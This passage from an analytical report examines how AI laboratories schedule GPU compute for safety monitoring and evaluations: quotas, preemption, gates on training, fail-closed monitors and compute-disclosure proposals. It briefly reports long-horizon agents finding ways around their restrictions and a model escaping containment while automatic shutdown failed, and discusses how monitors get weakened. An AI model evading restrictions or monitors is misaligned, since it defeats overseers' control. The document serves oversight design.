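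AWS calls the simplest kind of reservation "strict resource control". A team turns off both lending and borrowing, so other teams can't use its GPUs even when they are idle. Its quota has to cover its peak demand, because it can't borrow in an emergency. If monitoring normally needed 200 GPUs but sometimes needed 350 (invented numbers), the laboratory would have to reserve 350, and 150 would usually be idle.

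A quota also doesn't guarantee that suitable GPUs are free. Kueue's quotas aren't tied to particular servers, so an oversight team could have 64 GPUs left in its quota while the free ones are broken or scattered. Kueue can check whether the available servers have room before it starts a job, but if they don't, the check only keeps the job waiting. A newer feature, still in early testing, lets administrators let Kueue evict running jobs when the free GPUs are in the wrong places. That would address fragmentation, which preemption handled poorly on Microsoft's Philly cluster.

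### Lending idle GPUs

Lending recovers most of the idle time if the borrowers leave quickly. If oversight reclaims its 64 GPUs six times a day, and the borrowers lose 10 minutes of work each time, the laboratory wastes 64 GPU-hours a day instead of 768.

Unless an administrator changes the default settings, Kueue never evicts a job from another queue to return borrowed quota. An oversight team could lend its GPUs for an idle afternoon and find a three-week training job on them the next morning. The reservation would still appear in the configuration, but the team's evaluations would have to wait for the training job to finish.

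Two other settings allow the lender to reclaim its quota. Under `LowerPriority`, the lender's jobs can evict only borrowers with lower priority. With AWS's sample ranking, an evaluation job with priority 50 couldn't evict a training job with priority 75, even from the oversight team's own quota. Under `Any`, the lender can evict borrowers whatever their priority. A laboratory that ranks training above evaluation but still wants to guarantee a share for evaluation needs `Any`.

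*Preemptible TrainJobs with Kueue, Checkpointing, and Inference Coexistence*, from Alauda, a company that sells Kubernetes software, gives an example in which the only GPU is reserved for inference workloads, which never borrow and can always take it back. Training jobs can borrow the GPU only when it is idle. In an oversight version, the oversight team would own all 64 GPUs, and capability jobs could only borrow them.

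Evicting a borrower must also waste little work. If the 2,048-GPU run borrowed 64 of its GPUs, taking those back could stop the whole run and waste 853 GPU-hours. The laboratory should therefore lend only to jobs that fit entirely within the borrowed share or can continue without it. It could also use Kueue's lending limit to hold some GPUs back, for example by lending 48 and keeping 16 free for safety monitors that can't wait five minutes for a borrower to save its work.

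If a surge requires more than the 64 GPUs, Kueue's standard rules don't let oversight jobs evict other teams' work unless an administrator has allowed eviction while borrowing. The administrator can set a maximum priority for jobs that can be evicted, so that an investigation could displace data generation but not the main pretraining run.

Kueue's alternative, Fair Sharing, lets queues evict one another's jobs until each has an equal or weighted share of the quota available for borrowing. One of its strategies may evict small jobs first, regardless of their priority or when they started. If a queue contains both training and evaluation jobs, this strategy could evict the evaluations, so oversight jobs should have their own queue.

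### A guaranteed budget per period

A laboratory could reserve a set amount of GPU time for oversight work instead of reserving particular GPUs. For example, it could guarantee 100 GPUs for six hours in every 24, or 600 GPU-hours a day. The scheduler could choose when to provide those six hours, and capability work could use the GPUs for the other 18.

This freedom can leave long gaps. If the scheduler provides the six hours at the start of one day and at the end of the next, oversight gets nothing for 36 hours in between. In general, if oversight gets its GPUs for *Q* hours in every period of *P* hours, the longest gap is:

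2(*P* − *Q*)

A shorter period reduces the gap. If oversight gets 1.5 hours in every six, its total GPU time stays the same, but the longest gap falls to nine hours. The GPUs then switch between oversight and other work up to four times as often, and each switch takes time because models have to be saved and loaded.

A budget like this suits evaluations that are due in a day or two, but not reviews with a 30-minute target. To keep the gap below 30 minutes while reviews use the GPUs a quarter of the time, the period could be no longer than 20 minutes. With periods that short, a large training run could spend most of its share saving and restarting. Continuous monitoring therefore needs GPUs that are always reserved for it, or that are lent only to jobs that can leave almost immediately.

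Schedulers often use a weaker kind of budget called fair share, which lowers a user's priority after heavy use. UChicago DSI halves the weight of past use every two days. It counts each hour of a protected job as four hours and each hour of a hands-on session as eight. These multipliers discourage people from running everything in the protected and hands-on classes, and they could help stop capability teams from using the priority meant for oversight.

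But fair share could also penalise the oversight team for doing its job. The team might run many more evaluations than usual in the week of a major release, which would move its jobs down the queue. A laboratory could exempt oversight jobs from fair share, or count them against the share of the team whose model they test. The second option would give that team a reason to ask for fewer tests, so it shouldn't decide how many to run.

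### Making capability work wait

Under gating, capability work can't get too far ahead of its oversight. A delay in oversight therefore hurts the capability team too, so that team has a reason to help prevent it.

In the earlier backlog example, agents run on 1,000 GPUs, and monitoring has 150 GPUs instead of the 200 it needs. If the laboratory slows the agents once new records would wait 30 minutes for review, the slowdown begins after an hour and a half. From then on, the agents can produce records only as fast as 150 GPUs can review them, which is enough for agents on 750 GPUs. The other 250 agent GPUs have to stop, five times the number taken from monitoring.

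A team that controls both groups of GPUs has a strong reason to give the 50 back. But if one team took the GPUs and the gate stops another team's agents, the wrong team is delayed. To prevent this, the laboratory could reserve separate GPUs for each team's monitoring, so that a team that diverts them slows only its own agents.

Checkpoint evaluations need a different kind of gate. If a 1,000-GPU training run stops for each evaluation, a six-hour evaluation leaves up to 6,000 GPU-hours unused. A three-day queue before the evaluation raises this to as much as 78,000 GPU-hours.

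The laboratory could instead let training run for up to 24 hours past the last approved checkpoint. A six-hour evaluation would then cause no delay. If the evaluation took 78 hours including the queue, training would stop after 24 hours and wait for the other 54, leaving 54,000 GPU-hours unused. If the result were bad, the laboratory might have to discard up to 24,000 GPU-hours of training. This is a reasonable trade for a checkpoint because the laboratory can go back to it, but the evaluation should finish before a release or before an agent gets access to sensitive systems.

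A gate can also cause a deadlock. Suppose a training run stops to wait for its evaluation but keeps all its GPUs, and the evaluation needs some of those GPUs to start. Each job waits for the other, as in the example with two locks. Raising the evaluation's priority won't help unless the scheduler can also evict the run.

The solution is for the waiting run to give its GPUs to the evaluation. If the evaluation needs 600 GPU-hours and divides evenly across all 1,000 GPUs, it would take 36 minutes. Saving the run would take 200 seconds and restarting it 10 minutes, so training would stop for about 50 minutes instead of six hours. Many evaluations won't divide this well, but even a partial handover would avoid the deadlock.

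### Gates in schedulers and at OpenAI

Kueue's admission checks, which are extra conditions that administrators can add, could serve as a gate. Kueue starts a job only when all of its checks are ready. A laboratory could write a check that becomes ready when the evaluation of the previous checkpoint has finished. Kueue can also stop a queue from starting new jobs, and either let the running ones finish or evict them.

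An admission check applies when a job starts, so it wouldn't stop a month-long training run halfway through. The laboratory could divide the run into shorter jobs, each with its own check, or put the gate at a step the run repeats. OpenAI's Control Room takes the second approach by checking permissions when a job requests output from a model. This works for reinforcement learning, which constantly needs new output. Ordinary pretraining doesn't generate text as it learns, so it would probably need a different gate.

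OpenAI also stopped work on a much larger scale after the Hugging Face break-in. It paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to execute code, then examined each type of work before letting it resume. Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release stopped for two weeks. In August 2026, the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff did smaller runs and evaluations.

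OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security requirements. It moved safety and alignment work to the more secure environments first, while many other jobs waited. This order matters for any gate that depends on test results, because the gate can't open while the tests are blocked.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI describes that standard as a long-term aim and is still working on the rules. Such a gate would make evaluation delays very visible, because a late result would leave the argument for continuing incomplete.

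### The pressure on a slow monitor

Once a monitor can stop valuable work, people have a reason to make it faster or less sensitive. More GPUs would make it faster without weakening it. The laboratory could also use a smaller model, review fewer records or require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, any of which could make the monitor miss more problems.

The benefits of a weaker monitor are easier to see than the harms. If a monitor wrongly pauses 1% of 2,000 agent sessions a day for 30 minutes each, it wastes 10 hours a day, and the people affected will complain. Suppose a change halves the false alarms but makes the monitor miss one serious incident a year. Staff will notice the five hours saved on the first day, but they may not learn about the missed incident for months, if ever.

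Monitoring also takes compute away from research. The Next Web reported that, according to an OpenAI spokesperson, the company's roughly 20% overhead reflects internal research and OpenAI won't pass it on to customers. Research teams could therefore see a monitor that uses less compute as a way to get more GPUs.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that OpenAI introduced after agents designed for long tasks found ways around their restrictions. The monitor reads an agent's whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. The user then reviews what happened and can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and later adjusted it to cause fewer unnecessary interruptions without weakening the safeguards.

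Before restoring access to the model, OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than had been caught before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. A laboratory could repeat such a test after every adjustment and reject any that reduced the number of bad actions caught. But a small set of past incidents can't show how well the monitor would detect new kinds of misbehaviour.

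Letting the user clear an alarm is quick, but the user also wants the work finished. For critical alerts, OpenAI instead pages its safety, security and research teams. This takes more staff time, but the people delayed by the pause aren't the only ones who decide whether to end it.

### When the monitor is down

If a monitor stops working, the lack of alerts can look like a clean result. A gate therefore needs a rule for missing results as well as bad ones.

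OpenAI designed Control Room to stop model output if Control Room fails. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the system also rejects requests if someone has turned it off or tampered with it, and keeps rejecting them until service returns. The rule covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to other research.

A similar rule could cover monitors. Each capability job could receive permission to run for 30 minutes, which the monitor would renew only while its reviews were up to date. If the monitor crashed or fell too far behind, the permission would expire even if nobody noticed. The automatic stop also needs regular testing. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports a case where an alert came within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half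 hours.

If workloads stop by default whenever the monitor is down, capability teams have a direct interest in its reliability. If a monitor is down for 0.1% of the year, or nearly nine hours, a 1,000-GPU workload loses about 8,800 GPU-hours, plus any restart time. Because the teams would lose no GPU time without this rule, it gives them a reason to pay for a backup monitor.

The rule can also stop oversight, because Control Room covers evaluations as well as training and an outage would halt both. If a laboratory's automated investigators used the same gate, they could stop just when staff needed them to find out what had gone wrong. A separate, restricted route for these investigators would avoid this. The laboratory could also let low-risk jobs, such as those without tools or network access, continue during an outage.

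### Which remedy fits which delay

| Why oversight is late | Remedy | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Capability work has higher assigned priority | Change the ranking, or reserve GPUs for oversight | Less GPU time for capability work |
| Other jobs keep interrupting a short task that the evaluation needs | Priority inheritance | The scheduler needs a record of the dependency |
| A lower-priority job holds the GPUs for days | Preemption, with time to save a checkpoint | Can stop a whole training run |
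| The oversight team has used up its quota | A larger quota, or permission to borrow and evict | Other teams get less |
| Borrowers are using oversight's GPUs | Eviction of borrowers regardless of priority | Borrowers lose some work |
| Free GPUs are scattered across servers | Whole servers kept free, or evictions that clear them | Idle servers or lost work |
| A batch of evaluations waits for its own earlier jobs | More GPUs, or less GPU time per evaluation | Higher priority doesn't help |
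| Reviews arrive faster than monitoring can process them | Spare monitoring capacity, or a gate that slows the agents | Idle GPUs or slower agents |
| Other work slows a monitor on the same GPU | Preemption within the chip, or a separate partition | Slower background work or unused capacity |
| Long prompts delay a monitor on a shared model server | Split prompts and put the monitor's requests first | Slower answers for other users |
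| Training continues before the evaluation finishes | A gate at chosen checkpoints | Idle or reassigned GPUs |
| The monitor has stopped working | Stop high-risk work by default, and keep a backup monitor | Every outage interrupts research |

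## Who sets the priorities, and how outsiders could check them

Neither priority inheritance nor a priority ceiling can correct the problem if a laboratory has given its safety evaluations a low priority or a small quota. People make those choices, often in a budget meeting months before any job is queued.

### How oversight gets its budget

Laboratories publish little about these decisions. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, meaning extra GPUs for new projects, and senior managers decided whether they got it.

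Anthropic appears to plan at an even higher level. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes the registration statement that Anthropic filed with US regulators in October 2026, which describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool" for research, customers and internal use. Anthropic plans the pool as a whole, without separate accounts for each workload. Demand has historically exceeded supply, so somebody else probably wanted any GPU that oversight gets.

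A refused budget request is harder to trace than a delayed job. When managers refuse a request, nobody submits the job, so the scheduler's records show no wait.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. This figure is unrelated to OpenAI's later estimate that monitoring adds about 20% to inference compute.

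The wording left a lot open. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%, and listed several possible readings. If OpenAI had secured 10,000 GPUs by July 2023 (an invented number), they would have worked out as follows:

| Reading of the pledge | GPUs for the team | Total over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in each year | 2,000 throughout | 8,000 GPU-years |
| 5% in each year | 500 throughout | 2,000 GPU-years |
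| 1% a year at first, the rest in year four | 100 for three years, then 1,700 | 2,000 GPU-years |

All three were also tied to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. If its capacity later grew tenfold, even 2,000 GPUs would be 2% of the total.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after about ten months. Six people familiar with its work told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20%. Managers repeatedly refused its requests for GPUs and routinely rejected its flex requests. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute."

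Five sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the team's only member with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. If so, the team's allocation depended on one executive's standing.

The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's questions. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike publicly and wrote that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. The passages Kahn quotes don't mention the missing compute. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, a short summary of a New Yorker investigation, later put the team's share at 1% to 2%.

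OpenAI could have argued that it hadn't broken the pledge. The 2023 announcement said that many teams would contribute to the work, so OpenAI might have counted their compute too, and under the third reading most of the compute wasn't due until 2026. A pledge that nobody can test for three years does little to help a team get GPUs when it needs them.

### Safety work first in August 2026

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI decided to have its engineers move safety and alignment work to more secure environments first, while many jobs involving its Astra model waited. This time the company publicly ranked safety work ahead of other work when both were waiting to be moved.

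The ranking covered the engineers' work and places in the secure environments. It didn't necessarily apply to GPUs, so a safety evaluation that moved first could still have queued behind training jobs. OpenAI didn't say how many safety jobs were waiting or how long the move took.

Whether other work depended on the safety results may help explain the different treatment. In 2026, OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment before starting its largest planned reinforcement learning run, so delaying safety work would also have delayed that run. The Superalignment team was doing long-term research, and no product seems to have depended on its results.

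### What the law requires

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories to its safety chapter commit to giving the people who manage severe risks appropriate resources, including computing power. The code doesn't set a minimum share of compute or a maximum wait for it, so a dispute would depend on what "appropriate" means.

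In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, they agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, with independent auditors and oversight by a board committee. The accord does not specify an amount of compute for safety research.

### Proposals to publish how laboratories use compute

Anthropic published its own figures in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that the 6% estimate covers July 13 to 20. Gan notes that it relies on best-effort labels for that single week.

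Anthropic also counted its monitors' interventions, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news article. One monitor checks agents' actions before they happen. In August 2026, it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion actions, or over 20,000. Another checks records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to people for review. These counts show how much the monitors caught, but not how long transcripts waited for a reviewer.

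The AI Futures Project, a research group, proposed a much more detailed system in November 2026. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, call it Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures. It works in four steps:

1. The company logs every workload, with its GPU-hours, the type of GPU, who ran it and when. An entry for a monitor also identifies the workloads that it monitors.
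2. AI classifiers and staff sort the workloads into those that advance capabilities and those that don't. The company converts different chips to a common unit and estimates how much compute was idle.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, likely errors and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the non-capabilities group.
4. An independent auditor checks the disclosure.

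In Dean and Larsen's example, capability research gets 64% of the compute, customers 19%, safeguard classifiers 4% and other research 4%. Another 7% is idle, and 2% serves customers whose data feeds back into training.

The main purpose is to let outsiders verify that a company has slowed down. In the version on the project's blog, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capability work at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly improving itself) by a year. They published quickly and say they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

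A company could evade the system by running capability work on outside computers or mislabelling it. Dean and Larsen think the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that further checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error could be larger than the 4% that safeguard classifiers receive in their example.

One proposal is to put the disclosures first in the safety frameworks that large developers must publish under SB 53, a California law, and then in a channel with stronger penalties for false statements, such as financial reports.

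### Who should give up the compute

If a laboratory decides to spend more on safety, the compute has to come from customers or from capability research. Gan's model compares the two by how much each reduces the risk of catastrophe for a given loss to customers. It assumes that:

- The laboratory starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers.
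- Total compute doubles every six months. At full speed, AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts in 18 months, with a 75% probability that people lose control of it.
- Halving capability research's share slows it to about 71% of its pace (1/√2).
- Half of the initial rate of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and the rest varies with the square root of safety research's share.
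- A regulator allows customers to lose services worth up to 11.5% of what they would have received in those 18 months. No capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

The value of the service also depends on the square root of customers' compute. An 11.5% loss of value therefore corresponds to cutting their compute to 0.885², or 78%, of its original amount, which is 35.2% of the total instead of 45%. Giving the difference to safety research raises its share from 5% to 14.8% and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. If the laboratory concentrates the extra safety compute near the beginning, the probability falls to 51% with the same loss of value to customers. Safety research then starts with more than a third of all compute and is back at 5% by the halfway point in capability.

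Each percentage point of compute taken from capability research also delays the endpoint by 0.11 months, or about three days, which lets safety researchers learn more before stronger models arrive. At the allocation Gan examines, taking a point from capability research reduces cumulative risk by 25% more than taking it from customers. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will release when it finishes.

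Which source is cheaper therefore depends on how much of that released compute customers could use. Customers are the cheaper source if they would end up with more than 63.5% of all compute (Gan's threshold), and capability research is cheaper if they would end up with less.

The best source of extra safety compute also depends on capability research's current share. If that share is above about 64%, taking compute from capability research sacrifices less than taking it from customers, however much compute customers could use later. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that extra safety compute there should come from slowing capability work. But that 73% includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so capability research's share could be below 64%.

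The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and isn't an estimate of the real risk. Using 25% instead doesn't change the threshold, and early safety spending then cuts the probability to 14%. Other assumptions matter more. For example, if the value of customers' service levels off faster as they get more compute, the threshold can rise above 100%, and taking compute from capability research then always sacrifices less.

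Gan's model covers safety research, which builds knowledge over months. In the model, safety compute starts work immediately, but a real evaluation might wait three days for its share of compute.

### Why a share of compute doesn't show whether oversight is on time

A laboratory could give oversight 20% of its compute and still miss every deadline. Suppose it has 1,000 GPUs and promises oversight 33,600 GPU-hours a week, exactly 20%. It saves a checkpoint each morning from Monday to Thursday and decides the next morning whether to continue training. The scheduler gives oversight nothing on weekdays and 700 GPUs for the 48 hours of the weekend. That comes to 33,600 GPU-hours, so the laboratory has kept its promise, but every result arrives after the decision that needed it. (The numbers here and in the rest of this section are invented unless a source is named.)

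Bad scheduling can even increase oversight's share of GPU time. If the scheduler evicts a six-hour evaluation after four hours and restarts it from the beginning, the evaluation uses ten hours of GPU time, so its share rises by two thirds and its result comes later. Conversely, the Shanghai laboratory's trial coordinator finished evaluations sooner by wasting less GPU time, which would reduce oversight's share.

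Some better measures are:

| Measure | What to count | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| 99th-percentile wait | Time from the request for GPUs to the start of the job | Many tiny jobs can hide long waits for a few large ones |
| Missed deadlines | Decisions made before the required evaluation had finished | The laboratory may require fewer evaluations or set later deadlines |
| Activity reviewed in time | Share of all agent activity reviewed within, say, 30 minutes of the action | Reviews may be quick but shallow |
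| Evictions of oversight jobs | Number of evictions, GPU-hours lost and delay to each result | Jobs that never start can't be evicted |
| Time lost to priority inversion | Hours that oversight jobs waited while lower-priority jobs held GPUs they could have used | Always zero if oversight has the lowest priority |

Suppose 980 of 1,000 evaluations start within five minutes and the other 20 wait three days. The median wait is at most five minutes and the average is about an hour and a half, but the 99th percentile is three days. If the 20 slow evaluations are for the largest new model, an outsider who sees only the average will miss the delays that matter. A laboratory should therefore report waiting times for large and small jobs separately. It should also list the requests that managers refused.

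The percentage reviewed in time should be calculated from all agent activity. If monitors cover 90% of that activity and review 80% of what they cover in time, the laboratory has reviewed 72% of all activity in time. Publishing only the 80% figure would leave out the 10% of activity that nobody monitored.

A laboratory that ranks evaluations last will never record a priority inversion for them, because no job has a lower priority. It should therefore report both priority inversions and how long evaluations waited behind higher-priority capability work. Outsiders could use the two figures to tell whether the scheduler or the ranking needs to change.

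### Checking the figures

Much of the data for these measures already exists in job logs like the ones Shanghai AI Laboratory published. Dean and Larsen's proposed log would help measure late reviews. It records when each workload ran and which workloads each monitor covered, so an auditor could compare when a workload ran with when its monitor ran. It doesn't record when a job joined the queue, when its result was due, its priority or whether the scheduler evicted it. It also puts evaluations in the same broad category as coding agents and the output that models generate during reinforcement learning. Adding the missing entries and a separate label for evaluations would make the log much more useful for checking oversight.

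Outsiders couldn't check the priorities without the company's help. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* presents estimates of the total compute that five leading developers use, but readers can't tell from a total which jobs were waiting. Anthropic says it plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access similar to what its own risk assessment teams have.

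An auditor who can see evidence may not be able to publish it. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help its competitors. A company might object less to publishing waiting times, because a 99th-percentile wait reveals little about how the company trains its models. The auditor would still need to see the full logs.

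*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) warns that auditing thousands of agents in real time will be extremely difficult, and that close ties between evaluators and the industry have damaged trust. Checking deadlines is easier because an auditor can do it afterwards from a random sample of jobs. The auditor could also submit realistic evaluations without warning and time them. If these evaluations started much sooner or later than the published figures suggested, the company would have to explain why.

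### The case against fixed shares

Safety work usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so, as Anthropic cautions, its share of compute doesn't show how much effort a company puts into it. A fixed share could also waste compute. If oversight needs 4% of 1,000 GPUs in a normal week and 15% before a release, a 20% share leaves 160 GPUs unused in a normal week, or about 27,000 GPU-hours. Lending them to other teams would avoid the waste, but the laboratory would no longer be using 20% for oversight. The oversight team might run unnecessary tests to protect its share.

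Deadlines don't require anyone to use up a quota, but keeping the slowest 1% of waits short takes spare GPUs or evictions. A laboratory could limit the need for either by guaranteeing prompt access to GPUs only for live monitoring and for evaluations that an important decision depends on.

Labeling work as safety or capability is a different problem, because the same work can make a model both safer and more capable. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also helps safety. Under that rule, training a model to be more honest could count as capability work if customers also found the model more useful. A company that chose its own labels would probably count the same training as safety work.

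In Gan's model, this overlap matters more than most other uncertainties about safety research. Gan tested fixed rules chosen before anyone knew how well safety research worked. In every case where safety work didn't advance capabilities, the rule chosen under an 11.5% limit on customers' losses came within 0.15 percentage points of the best rule tested for that case. When safety work did advance capabilities and customers could use all the released compute, the gap reached 5.9 points.

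Measuring timeliness avoids part of this dispute, because an auditor needs to know only which results a decision depended on and whether they arrived before it was made. People could still disagree about which evaluations a decision should depend on. A laboratory could publish a list of these evaluations before training begins, so that it couldn't quietly drop one that was running late. But its records would still show that it met every deadline even if the evaluations were weak.
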